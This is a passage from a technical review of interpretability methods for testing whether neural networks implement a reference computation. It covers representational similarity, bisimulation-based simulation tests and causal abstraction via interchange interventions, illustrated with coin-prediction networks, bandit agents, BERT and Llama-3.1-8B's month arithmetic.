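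*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) later tested six open language models not trained on such processes. The models read sequences of 20,000 letters generated by 40 hidden Markov models. Linear probes recovered the beliefs with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99, while shuffled or random beliefs scored very low. For two of the four families of process, next-symbol probabilities could not account for the result. However, activations on sequences with little or no memory also gave surprisingly high scores for beliefs computed from recent letters, so part of the R² reflects generic structure. Replacing the belief inside the activations moved the predictions towards those the new belief implied, though the researchers concede that the part of the belief encoding the next symbol could explain this shift.

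Results are weaker in text that looks like ordinary language. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) hides one of eight states in the way documents are written. A regression on the best layer of a model trained on these documents predicted the beliefs with an R² of 0.49. Its most likely state was correct 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for an optimal observer. Regression on a control model also picked the correct state more often than chance, although its R² was low.

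### How representation and function come apart

The main objection to geometric comparison is that a network's hidden arrangement and its behaviour can vary independently. Braun and colleagues prove this for the two-layer linear network. If X now holds the inputs as columns, the dot products between hidden states, on which both RSA and CKA depend, are:

```
before the change of coordinates:   XᵀW₁ᵀW₁X
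after it:                           XᵀW₁ᵀ(QᵀQ)W₁X
```

The outputs are identical, but the dot products stay the same for every possible input only if QᵀQ is the identity, meaning that Q is a rotation or reflection. Any other Q can give two networks with the same function and different geometry. Changing W₂ while keeping W₁ fixed leaves the hidden geometry exactly the same but changes the function the network computes.

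To see how much this matters, the researchers randomly varied networks' weights among settings that solve a task perfectly. When they didn't limit the size of the hidden activity, RSA scores fluctuated unpredictably, whether or not the two networks computed the same function. Using linear regression to predict one network's activity from another's distinguished these cases little better. The R² was only slightly higher on average for networks with the same function, and depended mainly on what kind of solution each had found.

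Noise in the weights removes most of this freedom. Braun and colleagues calculate the expected error when small random disturbances hit either the inputs or the weights. With suitably scaled noise, and leaving out constants, the extra error is proportional to:

```
noise in the inputs:    ‖W₂W₁‖²
noise in the weights:   ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖²
```

The first expression contains only the product W₂W₁, which Q leaves unchanged, so robustness to noisy inputs does not constrain Q. The second counts the hidden activity and the readout weights separately. Suppose a network has one hidden unit, one input equal to 1 and a required output of 1. Weights of 1 and 1 give a total of 2, while weights of 10 and 0.1 produce the same output but give a total of 100.01. In general, the solutions that minimise this total all have the same dot products between hidden states, fixed by the training data, so RSA between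 two such networks is meaningful.

Similar effects appeared in nonlinear networks trained to recognise handwritten digits. Braun and colleagues rescaled units, duplicated them, or added units with no outgoing weights, similar to Network C's counter. These changes left the outputs the same, but the altered networks generally lost accuracy faster when noise was added to the weights. Duplicated units were more robust because their noise averaged out. Good performance on new data did not restrict the geometry. Training that favours small weights may therefore make geometric comparison more trustworthy. However, Braun and colleagues describe this as a bias of such training, not a general principle, so a tester has to argue in each case that it applies.

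Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, reach what sounds like the opposite conclusion: representational similarity guarantees functional similarity. The two results are compatible because the terms mean different things. Let Z₁ and Z₂ be two representations of an input X, and Y the answer to some task. In the simplest version:

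```
functionally similar for Y:      I(Z₂; Y | Z₁) = I(Z₁; Y | Z₂) = 0
representationally similar:      I(Z₂; X | Z₁) = I(Z₁; X | Z₂) = 0
```

The first line requires that neither representation adds information about the answer Y once the other is known, and the second requires the same for the whole input X. If Y is a fixed function of X, the second line implies the first.

Almudévar and Ortega make this measurable by counting only usable information, meaning what a chosen family of predictors can extract. If the predictors are linear maps, representational similarity is the lower of the two R² values from predicting each representation from the other. After twenty flips, a linear map predicts Network A's state perfectly from Network B's, but a linear map from A's state explains only a twentieth of the variance in B's, so the score is 0.05. The two networks are still functionally similar,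 because their states hold the same information about the next flip. Across 12,459 pairs of layers from image-recognition networks, functional similarity was often high even when representational similarity was low, and almost always high when representational similarity was close to 1.

Braun and colleagues use "function" for what the whole network outputs with its own readout, while Almudévar and Ortega use it for what a suitable readout could obtain. Two linear networks that share W₁ but not W₂ compute different functions in the first sense but are functionally similar in the second. A perfect match in geometry therefore guarantees only that a suitable readout could obtain the reference model's answers from the network's state, not that the network's own readout does.

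### Comparing how states change

RSA and CKA also don't measure how activity changes over time. Two networks could each store an input as a pattern of activity that shrinks by half at every step in one network and by a tenth in the other. At any step, the two arrangements of patterns would be identical apart from overall size, so both scores would be perfect even though one network loses the input much faster. Hennig and colleagues found a difference of this kind when they timed how long their networks took to return to rest.

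Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues proposed a more general comparison in *Beyond geometry* (2023), called dynamical similarity analysis. The tester records each system's activity over time and stacks every state with several recent ones to form a longer vector x. A nonlinear system often looks nearly linear in such a longer description, so the tester fits a matrix that predicts each vector from the one before. The score is the smallest difference between the two matrices that any rotation or reflection C can achieve:

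```
xₙ₊₁ ≈ M xₙ                               (one matrix M for each system)
distance = min over C of ‖M₁ − C M₂ C⁻¹‖
```

In the forgetting example with a single unit and no stacking, the matrices are the numbers 0.5 and 0.9. No choice of C changes either number, so the distance is 0.4.

The original method fits M only from past states, with no separate term for the current input. It therefore suits a system that runs without input better than one like the coin predictor, where each flip determines the next change. The distance also doesn't measure outputs.

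*Beyond DSA* (2026) bases its comparison on conjugacy, a stricter notion from the mathematics of dynamical systems. Two systems are conjugate if an invertible map translates the states of one into the states of the other, and updating a state and then translating it gives the same result as translating it and then updating. Networks A and B are not conjugate because Network B has far more possible states than Network A, so no invertible map can pair them up. The simulation test also matches individual states and updates, but its map need not be invertible.

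## Testing whether each system can simulate the other

Comparing behaviour tests only a state machine's outputs, while probes, RSA and CKA test its states at separate moments. The argument for a structural test is that a computation is the whole pattern of transitions and outputs, so two systems run the same computation only if their transitions and outputs both match.

If one fixed map translates every step of a network's run into a step of the reference model, a researcher can use the reference model to predict what the network will remember and do next. Mikulik and colleagues hope that tests for such a map could eventually sort agents into computationally equivalent classes, so that a finding about one agent would safely apply to the others in its class.

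### The exact definition

The definition comes from theoretical computer science. A trace is the full record of a run: the starting state, the first input, the next state, and so on to the end. Machine M simulates machine N if a single function φ turns states of N into states of M and meets two conditions:

```
transitions:  if s₀ x₁ s₁ … x_T s_T is a trace of N,
              then φ(s₀) x₁ φ(s₁) … x_T φ(s_T) is a trace of M
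outputs:      f_N(x, s) = f_M(x, φ(s))   for every state s of N and every input x
```

Because the current state and the input fix the next state, the transition condition means that φ translates N's starting state into M's and that, as with conjugacy, updating and translating give the same result in either order:

```
φ(g_N(x, s)) = g_M(x, φ(s))
```

The map from N to M shows that M simulates N, because it gives every run of N a counterpart in M. Computational equivalence requires simulation in both directions, and the two maps then pair the states N can reach one to one with the states M can reach.

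### The verdict on the coin networks

To test whether the reference model simulates Network B, let φ map each sequence stored by Network B to its counts. Storing another flip raises the matching count by one, as the reference model's update does, and the two systems give the same output. This holds for every sequence of up to twenty flips, so the reference model simulates Network B.

Simulation in the other direction would need a function that assigns one stored sequence to each pair of counts. The reference model is in the same state, (1, 1), after heads-tails and after tails-heads, but Network B is in two different states, and a function cannot send (1, 1) to both. Simulation in this direction therefore fails at the second flip, although the outputs never differ. Mikulik and colleagues call this a failure of injectivity.

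| | Does the reference model simulate it? | Does it simulate the reference model? |
|---|---|---|
| Network A | Yes | Yes |
| Network B | Yes | No |
| Network C | Yes | No |

The definition distinguishes Network A from Network B, but not Network B from Network C. When φ translates Network C's state, the conditions hold whether φ takes the counts from the slots or from the idle counter.

All three networks pass in the first column because, in the exact case, a minimal reference model can simulate any network whose behaviour matches its own. If two input histories leave the network in the same state, the network gives the same outputs after both, whatever inputs follow. The reference model always agrees with the network, so its later outputs are also the same after both histories. A minimal reference model has no two states that give the same outputs for all later inputs, so both histories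 must leave it in the same state. Each network state therefore has exactly one translation, and φ exists. Matching behaviour does not guarantee that the network can simulate the reference model.

### From exact to approximate simulation

Exact equality is too strict for trained networks, whose activations are continuous and whose outputs are at best very close to optimal. Control theorists had the same problem with systems that move through physical space. Girard and Pappas (2007), in *Approximation Metrics for Discrete and Continuous Systems*, solved it by asking only that the two systems' outputs begin close together and stay close. Their definition uses a relation, which is a list of pairs of states, one from each system. With a tolerance of δ, every pair (q₁, q₂) on the list must satisfy two conditions:

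```
1. the outputs at q₁ and q₂ differ by at most δ
2. for every step q₁ → q₁′ there is a step q₂ → q₂′ on the same input
   such that (q₁′, q₂′) is also on the list
```

If the second condition also holds with the two systems swapped, the relation is an approximate bisimulation. Setting δ to 0 gives the exact notions. Girard's *Symbolic Control of δ-GAS Systems* gives a practical reason for matching single steps. Finding the run of one system that best approximates a run of the other may require knowing the whole run, and it is easier to choose the match one transition at a time.

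The tolerance holds for every run, however long. Girard and Pappas used it to check that a hundred-dimensional system never enters an unsafe region. They built a ten-dimensional approximation, bounded its error, and found that the approximation stayed far enough from the region that the original system could not enter it. This took about 4 seconds, while computing where the original system could go took 51. The relation can also connect continuous systems to discrete ones. *Approximately bisimilar symbolic models for nonlinear control systems* (2007) studies when a continuous control system has an approximate equivalent with countably many states, which is much like comparing a network's activations with whole-number counts.

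Girard and Pappas state, however, that two deterministic systems are bisimilar exactly when they produce the same outputs on the same inputs, so for such systems exact bisimulation is no stricter than comparing outputs. In the approximate version, the smallest possible δ equals the distance between the two systems' behaviours. A relation can pair one state with several, such as (1, 1) with both heads-tails and tails-heads. Under bisimulation, all three coin networks are therefore equivalent to the reference model. Network B fails the test of Mikulik and colleagues only because they require a function, which allows each state only one translation.

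Mikulik and colleagues describe their relaxation as similar in spirit to approximate bisimulation, but theirs gives a weaker guarantee. Girard and Pappas let the outputs differ slightly and require the match between states to hold after every step. Mikulik and colleagues allow errors in both the states and the outputs, and they average these errors over a sample of runs. The average can be low even if the error on a rare history is large.

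### The experiments of Mikulik and colleagues

Mikulik and colleagues chose fourteen tasks whose optimal solutions they could calculate. In ten, the agent predicts the next observation. Three of these prediction tasks use coin flips and three use draws with three possible outcomes, with different prior probabilities in each task. The other four prediction tasks use numbers drawn from exponential or Gaussian distributions. The last four of the fourteen tasks are two-armed bandits, in which the agent repeatedly chooses between two levers with unknown average payouts. Two bandits pay 0 or 1 and two pay Gaussian amounts. Every episode lasts twenty steps and starts with new hidden parameters.

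For the prediction tasks, the reference model updates a few numbers, such as h and t. For a bandit that pays 0 or 1, its state is the counts of successes and failures for each lever. Choosing a lever is harder than predicting because a pull brings information as well as reward, so calculating the best choice directly requires looking ahead through all possible futures. Gittins indices avoid this search. A lever's index is a single number that depends only on that lever's own record. It is roughly the guaranteed payment per pull that would be as attractive as the option to keep trying the lever. The optimal agent pulls the lever with the higher index. Mikulik and colleagues calculated the indices in advance.

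The trained agents were recurrent networks with an LSTM layer, a standard memory layer that carries two vectors of activity from step to step. Their states had 64 numbers in the prediction tasks and 512 in the bandits. For each task, Mikulik and colleagues trained ten networks from different random starting points and compared each with the reference model.

1. They gave both agents the same history. In the prediction tasks this means the same observations. In a bandit, the agent's choices affect what it sees, so the trained network played and the reference model received the same actions and rewards.
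2. They reduced the network's state to the n directions in which it varied most, where n is the number of values in the reference model's state (two to four). They then whitened both sets of states, which means rescaling each direction to a variance of 1.
3. They fitted φ, a small neural network with three hidden layers, to predict one agent's state from the other's at the same step. The fitting used 500 episodes and the scoring another 500.
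4. They measured the state dissimilarity D_s, the mean squared error between the mapped states and the states the second agent actually held.
5. They computed the second agent's output from each mapped state. The output dissimilarity D_o is the difference between this output and the first agent's own.
6. They repeated the comparison in the other direction with a new map.

```
D_s = average of ‖φ(s_N) − s_M‖²
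D_o = average difference between f_N(x, s_N) and f_M(x, φ(s_N))
```

In the prediction tasks, the output difference is the KL divergence between the two predictions, summed over the episode. In the bandit tasks, it is the difference in expected reward. Mikulik and colleagues took the absolute value only after averaging, so better choices in some episodes can cancel worse choices in others.

Transferring a reference state into a network requires an extra step because the map supplies only two to four values, while the network needs all 64 or 512. Mikulik and colleagues set the remaining components to their averages over 500 episodes, converted the result back into ordinary activations, and let the network compute its output from them.

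After training, the networks behaved almost identically to the optimal agents. The reference model also simulated them well, with low state dissimilarity from network to reference in almost all cases and low output dissimilarity in both kinds of task. The networks did not always simulate the reference model accurately, and the output dissimilarity in that direction was too large to ignore. This fits the suspicion that the networks, like Network B, remember more than they need. The exact definition gives a yes or no, but these scores have no natural threshold, so judging them means comparing them with each other and with their values before training.

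### What each score adds

The procedure produces four numbers, and they differ in how much they say about the network's computation.

| Direction | State dissimilarity compares | Output dissimilarity compares |
|---|---|---|
| Network to reference | Counts decoded from the network with the true counts | The reference model's output from the decoded counts with the network's own output |
| Reference to network | A network state predicted from the counts with the actual one | The network's output from the predicted state with the reference model's output |

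State dissimilarity from network to reference is a decoding score. The map φ is a nonlinear probe, and because whitening gives each target a variance of 1, the mean squared error is roughly 1 − R². The probe is more restricted than most because it takes as input only the few directions in which the network's state varies most. The score still has all the limitations of decoding, and untrained networks often scored about as well as trained ones.

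Output dissimilarity in the same direction adds less evidence than it seems to. The tester feeds the decoded counts into the reference model's formula, not the network's readout. If the decoded counts are accurate and the network behaves optimally, both outputs must be close to the optimal one. The score therefore mostly reflects how accurately the counts can be decoded and how well the network performs the task. Network C would get a perfect score even if φ took the counts from its idle counter.

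The reverse direction is more demanding. A low state dissimilarity means that the counts determine the network's state in the directions the tester kept, so those directions contain no other information. To measure output dissimilarity, the tester constructs a state, puts it into the network and runs the network's own readout on it. This is the only one of the four scores that requires the tester to change the network's state.

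However, the projection can hide the surplus memory that the reverse direction is meant to detect. After exactly twenty flips, t is always 20 − h, so the reference model's state varies along a single line and the tester keeps one component of Network B's state. With coins drawn as in the task, the direction of greatest variance in Network B's state is the number of heads, which has eleven times the variance of any other direction, so keeping only that component discards the order of the flips. The counts then predict what remains without error, and a readout that adds up the slots gives the right prediction from the reconstructed state. Network B would therefore pass in both directions after twenty flips, even though it fails the exact test.

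In the trained networks, the discarded components held only 3% to 12% of the variance, depending on the task, but a network's readout could still depend on them. Resetting them to their averages might then degrade the output even in a network with no surplus memory, so a high output dissimilarity in the reverse direction can come from either surplus memory or the reset. A tester could distinguish these causes by applying the same reset to the network's own states, without any map, and measuring how much the outputs change.

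### Running on from a mapped state

At each step of a recorded run, the tester maps the network's state and compares the result with the reference model's state at that step. The reference model computes each state from its own previous state, and the tester never applies an update to a mapped state to see what state results.

If every mapped state on every possible run equals the reference model's state, the mapped sequence is a run of the reference model and the transition condition holds. This doesn't follow when there are small errors, because their effect on later states depends on the update. An update that multiplies differences by 1.5 turns an error of 0.001 into one of more than 3 after twenty steps, while an update that halves differences shrinks the same error toward zero. The two cases can still have identical state dissimilarities on recorded runs.

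A mapped state can also lie outside the states a network ever reaches. Suppose Network B rounds every slot unit to 0 or 1 after each prediction. On ordinary runs the rounding changes nothing, because the units are already at 0 or 1. Now consider its full state, without the projection. The three orders of two heads and one tail are equally likely, so the best map sends (2, 1) to their average, with the three head units at 2/3 and the three tail units at 1/3. Adding up the units gives two heads and one tail, so a readout that uses these sums correctly outputs 3/5. But rounding then turns the three slots into three heads, and the network continues with the wrong counts. The output score doesn't detect this error if the tester computes only one output from each mapped state before moving on to the next recorded state.

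In *ATLAS*, Éltető, Stachenfeld and colleagues (2026) use a multi-step version of this test. They map a state from the first system into the second, let the second system update it over a sequence of inputs, and map the resulting states back. The score compares these with the states the first system went through. Errors in the updates can build up over the sequence, as they would if the second system replaced the first.

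The test is harder when a run starts in the middle of an episode, because the mapped state then has to contain the whole history. Every episode begins in the same state, so a run that starts there would nearly reproduce the second system's own run, and the comparison would again mostly test decoding.

Mapping back also changes which direction exposes surplus memory, so that the test now fails when the reference model hosts the run. If a tester maps Network B's state to the counts, runs the reference model and maps the result back, the order of the flips is lost and the tester cannot recover the original state. In the other direction, the tester passes the counts through an ordinary Network B, which does not round, and can recover them intact.

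### A case where the true model was known

ATLAS uses an unknown agent's choices to work out how the agent learns. It trains many small recurrent networks to imitate the agent, then designs the next experiment to make the leading networks' predictions differ. A penalty on internal information pushes each network towards a few sparsely connected variables, which discourages surplus memory. Éltető and colleagues tested the system on two agents they had programmed themselves, so the reference model was exactly right.

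One agent used Q-learning. It keeps an estimated value Q for each of two actions, and after an action pays reward r it updates that action's value while leaving the other unchanged:

```
Q ← 0.9 · Q + 0.1 · r
```

It then chooses partly at random, favouring the action with the higher value. The other agent, a leaky actor-critic, tracks the recent rate of reward and separately adjusts its preferences, which fade over time.

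Éltető and colleagues judged the recovered networks by three measures. The first was how well a network predicted the agent's choices in new experiments, and the second was whether its variables depended on one another in the same pattern as the agent's. The third was a bisimulation score based on *Approximate Bisimulation*, a later article by Girard and Pappas, and on the work of Mikulik and colleagues. For this score they trained two maps with eight hidden layers each, measured the errors on ten sequences of 32 steps, and averaged the results for the two directions.

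For the Q-learning agent, the score after 100 ATLAS experiments matched the score after 500 experiments with random rewards. For both agents, the error in each direction was significantly lower after 100 ATLAS experiments than after 100 experiments with random rewards. By then, all eight ATLAS runs for each agent had also recovered the correct pattern of dependencies. Experiments in the style of human experts gave a bisimulation error similar to that of ATLAS for Q-learning and a higher one for the actor-critic. For the actor-critic, even 1,000 of these experiments did not fully recover the pattern.

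These results support the score, because it improved along with a separate check of the network's structure. They are weaker evidence that the score would detect a network that behaves correctly by a different method, since predictions, structure and bisimulation tended to improve together as the data grew. Testing the score on a network like Network B would be a better check of this.

Another flaw is that the score depends on the scale of the states, although Éltető and colleagues call it scale-invariant. They divide a mean squared error by a standard deviation. Multiplying all the relevant states by ten multiplies the squared error by a hundred and the standard deviation by ten, so the score becomes ten times larger. Dividing by the variance would remove this dependence, and the whitening that Mikulik and colleagues use also avoids it.

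### Who should generate the reference inputs

The reference inputs determine how much each history counts towards an average. For the coin, a tester could count every sequence of twenty flips once, or draw a new coin for each episode as the task does. Twenty heads in a row is one sequence in 1,048,576 under the first choice, but occurs in one episode in 21 under the second. A network that fails only on that sequence would look perfect in the first test and noticeably faulty in the second. Network B also appears further from the reference model under the first choice, where the best map from the counts misses 95% of the variance in the network's full state, compared with 63% under the second.

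In bandit tasks, unlike prediction tasks, an agent's choices affect what it sees, so it matters which agent is running. Mikulik and colleagues always used runs by the fully trained network, even when they examined networks at earlier stages of training. These runs show how the systems compare in situations that the trained network encounters, but they can miss faults that would appear only in situations its choices avoid. For example, a network that abandons a lever after two failures will never produce a history in which that lever fails twice and then pays off repeatedly, so the tester would not learn whether the network's state tracks the recovery.

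Kuo and colleagues instead generated the runs with the Bayes-optimal agent, which they called a more stringent condition. These runs test the network in situations that good play leads to, including some the network might not reach alone. But they leave out situations that follow the network's own mistakes, so neither set of runs contains the other.

Optimal play can also be very repetitive. The oracle bandit, one of Kuo and colleagues' tasks, has ten ordinary levers, one of which pays 5 while the others pay 1. An eleventh lever pays little, but the amount reveals which lever is the good one. The optimal agent pulls the eleventh lever first and the good lever for the remaining five steps. Since the payouts are fixed, it can produce only ten different runs. It never has partial knowledge, as an agent would after ruling out three ordinary levers by trying them. If hundreds of episodes were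 used to fit the map and hundreds more to score it, the second set would mostly repeat the first.

A broader option is to vary the environment. For the bisimulation score, Éltető and colleagues ran the known agent on 1,296 bandits, combining six starting reward probabilities for each lever, six rates of drift and six random seeds. The known agent still chose the actions, but conditions ranged from steady to rapidly changing. Adding runs by the trained network and runs with random actions would cover more of the histories that either agent's usual choices would not produce.

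ATLAS can also search for histories on which models disagree, instead of sampling histories at random. Its experiment designer starts from a random table of rewards and changes one entry at a time, keeping each change that makes the candidate models disagree more. It repeats this from 128 random starts. When Éltető and colleagues used it to distinguish two Q-learning agents with different learning rates, it produced long blocks in which one or both actions were rewarded, interrupted at particular points by a missing reward. Random sampling would rarely produce such a sequence. The same method could search for histories on which a network and its reference model diverge. A low dissimilarity on those histories would be much stronger evidence that the two match than a low average over typical runs.

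## Testing by swapping internal states

Network C's idle counter is always right, so a tester who reads the counts from it will find no state dissimilarity on any history. Recordings can't show that the counter doesn't affect the prediction. To find that out, the tester has to change the counter's value and see whether the prediction changes too. Part of a network plays the role of a variable in the reference model only if changing that part alters the output in the way that changing the variable would.

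Neural networks are unusually suitable for such experiments because a tester can overwrite any activation and run the network again with everything else unchanged. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) contrast networks with brains, economies and the weather, where nobody can measure and manipulate every small part exactly. Overwriting an activation with an arbitrary number could put the network in a state it never normally reaches, so an interchange intervention copies the value that the same part of the network has when the network runs on another input.

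### Moving a partial sum

The Stanford AI Lab post illustrates the method with a network that correctly adds three numbers, x, y and z. The hypothesis is that the network adds x and y to get a partial sum S, stores z separately, and then adds S and z. The network has three hidden units, and the tester suspects that one of them, L3, holds S. The tester will alter one run, called the base run, by inserting a value from another, called the donor run.

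1. Run the reference model on the base input (1, 3, 5). It computes S = 4 and outputs 9.
2. Run it on the donor input (4, 5, 6). It computes S = 9 and outputs 15.
3. Run it on (1, 3, 5) again, but set S to 9. The output is 9 + 5 = 14.
4. Record L3's activity while the network processes (4, 5, 6). Then run the network on (1, 3, 5), overwrite L3 with the recorded value, and let the network finish.

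An output of 14 is evidence that L3 holds the partial sum. Neither input would normally produce 14, which is the sum of the donor's first two numbers and the base's third number. Other hypotheses about L3 lead to different outputs.

| What L3 contributes to the output | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| The sum of the first two numbers | 14 |
| The first number only | 12 |
| The sum of all three numbers | 15 |
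| Nothing | 9 |

One swap can't rule out every alternative. The output would also be 12 if L3 stored the sum of the last two numbers, since 1 + 5 + 6 is 12. The tester therefore repeats the experiment with many pairs of inputs and runs a similar test on the unit that supposedly stores z.

### The square that must commute

Causal abstraction turns this comparison into a general definition. The tester needs one map that translates the network's states into values of the reference model's variables, and another that translates interventions on the network into interventions on the reference model. The two systems then form a square:

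```
network, ordinary run    ── overwrite L3 ──▶   network, altered run
        │                                            │
    translate                                    translate
        ▼                                            ▼
reference, ordinary run  ──── set S to 9 ────▶  reference, altered run
```

The tester can intervene on the network and then translate the result, or translate first and then intervene on the reference model. The square commutes if both routes end in the same place. The reference model is a causal abstraction of the network if this holds for every intervention covered by the map:

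```
translate( network under intervention i ) = reference model under translate(i)
```

The simulation test also required a commuting square, but its horizontal steps were the ordinary updates that follow an input. In this test, they are interventions, so the square must also commute for combinations of values that no input produces, such as a partial sum of 9 when the first two numbers are 1 and 3.

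In the most common version of the definition, each variable of the reference model corresponds to its own group of units, and some units may correspond to no variable. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger and colleagues give the example of a circuit that checks whether two pairs of bits match. In a small network that implements it, the variable for the first pair corresponds to two hidden units, and its value depends on whether their activities are equal. The four units in a later layer correspond to no variable.

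Geiger, Harding and Icard base implementation on causal abstraction in response to the triviality arguments. After a system has run, anyone can write a table that pairs its recorded states with the states of some computation, but the table doesn't show what would have happened if one of those states had been different. David Chalmers proposed a stricter criterion, which divides the physical system into parts and requires the causal relations between them to match those between the parts of the computation. Geiger, Harding and Icard use interventions to make this matching precise. In their view, explaining a system computationally means knowing what would happen if parts of it changed.

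This account fits the three coin networks well. The table of recorded states is equally good for Network C's counter and Network A's counts, and only changing those states explains why one of the two is irrelevant to the predictions. But the account assumes that computational explanation is a kind of causal explanation. Geiger, Harding and Icard adopt this assumption without defending it, and some philosophers, including Gualtiero Piccinini, reject it. The account also leaves open which maps a tester may use, and even a definition based on interventions is easy to satisfy if the allowed maps are flexible enough.

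### Interchange accuracy

Trained networks rarely satisfy the definition exactly, so testers report how often it holds:

```
interchange accuracy = share of (base, donor) pairs for which
                       the network's output after the swap
                       equals the reference model's output after the matching swap
```

An accuracy of 1 for every variable means that the square commutes for all the interventions tested. A unit with no effect on the output can still score above 0, because some swaps shouldn't change the output. Suppose the three numbers are random digits from 0 to 9. The base and donor have the same partial sum in 6.7% of pairs, so such a unit would have an interchange accuracy of 6.7%. In a task with two equally likely answers, this baseline is often about 50%. The tester needs to compare the score with the baseline or count only pairs for which the swap changes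 the reference model's answer.

The first large application was to language. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, trained two networks to decide whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. The sentences combined words such as "every", "some", "no" and "not". The reference model was an algorithm that compares matching phrases and combines the results, moving up a tree from single words to whole sentences. BERT, an early transformer language model, reached 88.5% accuracy on a hard test set after further training on the task, while a simpler recurrent network reached 46.3%.

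For each variable in the tree, the researchers took 1,000 sentence pairs that the network classified correctly and swapped activations between every two of these pairs, about a million swaps for each location in the network. They then looked for the largest subset within which every swap gave the reference model's answer, counting only subsets in which at least one swap changed that answer. For almost all the variables, some location in BERT passed this test on a substantial subset. The subsets for the recurrent network were much smaller.

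The same study trained probes on the activations. For the relation between the two object phrases, the probes succeeded at nearly every location, even after the score on random labels was subtracted. The swaps identified only a few locations, the best of them in BERT's fourth layer.

BERT's training partly explains its tree-like structure, because the training set also included phrases labelled with the relations that the reference model computes as intermediate results. Without these phrases, BERT's accuracy on the test set fell to 54.5%. The swaps therefore detected intermediate results that the researchers had trained BERT to produce, so the study tests the method better than it tests what networks learn from final answers alone.

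### Searching for the right subspace

In the 2021 study, the researchers chose candidate locations by hand and swapped all the activity there. This fails if a network spreads a variable over many units that also carry other variables. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example, a network that receives two bits, p and q, and reports whether both are 1. Its two hidden units hold the pair (p, q) rotated by 20 degrees, and it answers "true" if the sum of the two units' values exceeds 1.8.

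| Input (p, q) | Hidden units | Sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | (−0.34, 0.94) | 0.60 | false |
| (1, 1) | (0.60, 1.28) | 1.88 | true |

The network uses p as a separate variable but spreads it across both hidden units, so a test that swaps a single unit can miss it. Setting p to 1 in the first input should change the answer to "true". If the tester copies the first hidden unit from the second run into the first, the state becomes (0.60, 0.94), whose sum is 1.54, and the answer stays "false". If the tester first undoes the rotation, the two states are (0, 1) and (1, 1). Copying the first coordinate then gives (1, 1), which rotates back to (0.60, 1.28), and the answer becomes "true".

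Distributed alignment search learns the rotation from data:

1. Choose a variable of the reference model, a layer of the network, and the number k of dimensions that the variable may occupy.
2. Draw pairs of base and donor inputs. For each pair, use the reference model to calculate the correct output after the variable takes its donor value.
3. Run the network on both inputs, rotate the two activation vectors with a matrix R, copy the first k coordinates from donor to base, and rotate back.
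4. Let the network finish from the altered state, and measure how far its output is from the correct one.
5. Adjust R by gradient descent to reduce this error. The weights of the network and the reference model stay fixed.
6. Measure interchange accuracy on pairs that played no part in the training.

The training objective is the total error over the pairs:

```
minimise over R:   Σ loss( network output after the rotated swap,
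                           reference output after the matching swap )
```

The last step matters because R is flexible. BERT has 768 activations at each position, and a rotation of them has nearly 300,000 adjustable numbers, so a good fit to the training pairs can be misleading. For their main results, Geiger, Wu and colleagues report accuracies on training pairs, each the best of three attempts.

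In one of their tasks, a network received two pairs of objects and had to answer yes if the objects matched in both pairs or in neither, and no otherwise. The reference model computes whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. The search found subspaces in the first layer with accuracies of up to 1.00. Testing groups of whole units one by one reached only 0.60, and the whole units closest to the learned subspaces reached 0.73. A rival reference model that stores the identity of the first object scored no better than chance, about 0.5. Because the rival solves the task equally well, its low score is more informative than a perfect score alone would be.

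In untrained networks, the search couldn't raise the accuracy for small networks, but it did for networks with hidden layers far larger than the input. A high score can therefore sometimes come from the search itself.

Later versions remove some of the tester's choices. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns how many dimensions each variable needs, which testers previously had to find by trial and error. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) includes a separate subspace for activity that doesn't affect behaviour, which would hold Network C's counter. *Model Alignment Search* uses no reference model and learns maps between two networks. In a counting task, it could transfer the number of items from one network to another trained from a different random start.

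### How Llama adds months

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) used distributed alignment search to test how Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model, answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model might count around a cycle of twelve, or it might add 6 + 8 = 14 and then convert 14 to February. Both methods give the same answers, but earlier work had found that language models arrange the months in a circle, which suggests the first.

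On questions that went at most once around the cycle, the model was correct 82% of the time for months, 92% for weekdays and 97% for hours. Feucht and colleagues trained a separate search for each task and variable, and scored it on test pairs. For example, moving the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should make the model answer December, which is two months after October.

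At the last position of the prompt, interchange accuracy for the starting month, weekday or hour was above 95% just before the feed-forward block of layer 18. Just after the block, accuracy for the starting month was about 80 percentage points lower, while accuracy for the answer reached 100%. The block therefore seems to combine the starting point with the number of steps. The same pattern appeared in ordinary addition. Feucht and colleagues chose the subspace size with the best test score, so these figures are slightly optimistic, but that can hardly explain such a sharp change at the same place in four tasks.

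These swaps don't show which method the model uses, because the variable "answer" is February whether the model computed 14 or 2. To find out, the researchers copied the relevant part of the state from a months question into an unrelated addition prompt. After a swap from "six months after August", a model that had computed 14 should output 14. The model gave the expected sum in over 60% of swaps, counting 114 as 14, and never output a month. Questions with the same answer but different sums, such as 3 and 15 for March, always produced different numbers. Swaps in the other direction, from "6+8=" into a months question, produced February about as often as the model normally answered such questions correctly.

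The swaps also explained some of the model's mistakes. When the model gave a wrong answer, as it did for "twenty months after October", the swap still produced the correct sum (here 30) in 63% of cases. In those cases, the model had apparently added correctly but then failed to convert the sum into a month.

Geometry alone would have suggested a different conclusion, because probes at the last position didn't reliably find the circle until layers 22 to 25, well after the model had combined the inputs. The researchers traced the addition to 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that block. With so many possible outputs, success in over 60% of swaps is far above chance and is strong evidence that the sum is there, but it doesn't rule out that some answers also depend on another route.

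### Causal scrubbing

Interchange interventions usually change a variable's value and check that the output changes correctly. In 2022, Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* proposed making only changes that should leave the network's behaviour unchanged. The method represents a hypothesis as a simple diagram of the computation and matches each node to part of the network. It then replaces every activation with one from another input that the hypothesis treats as equivalent, starting from the output and working back.

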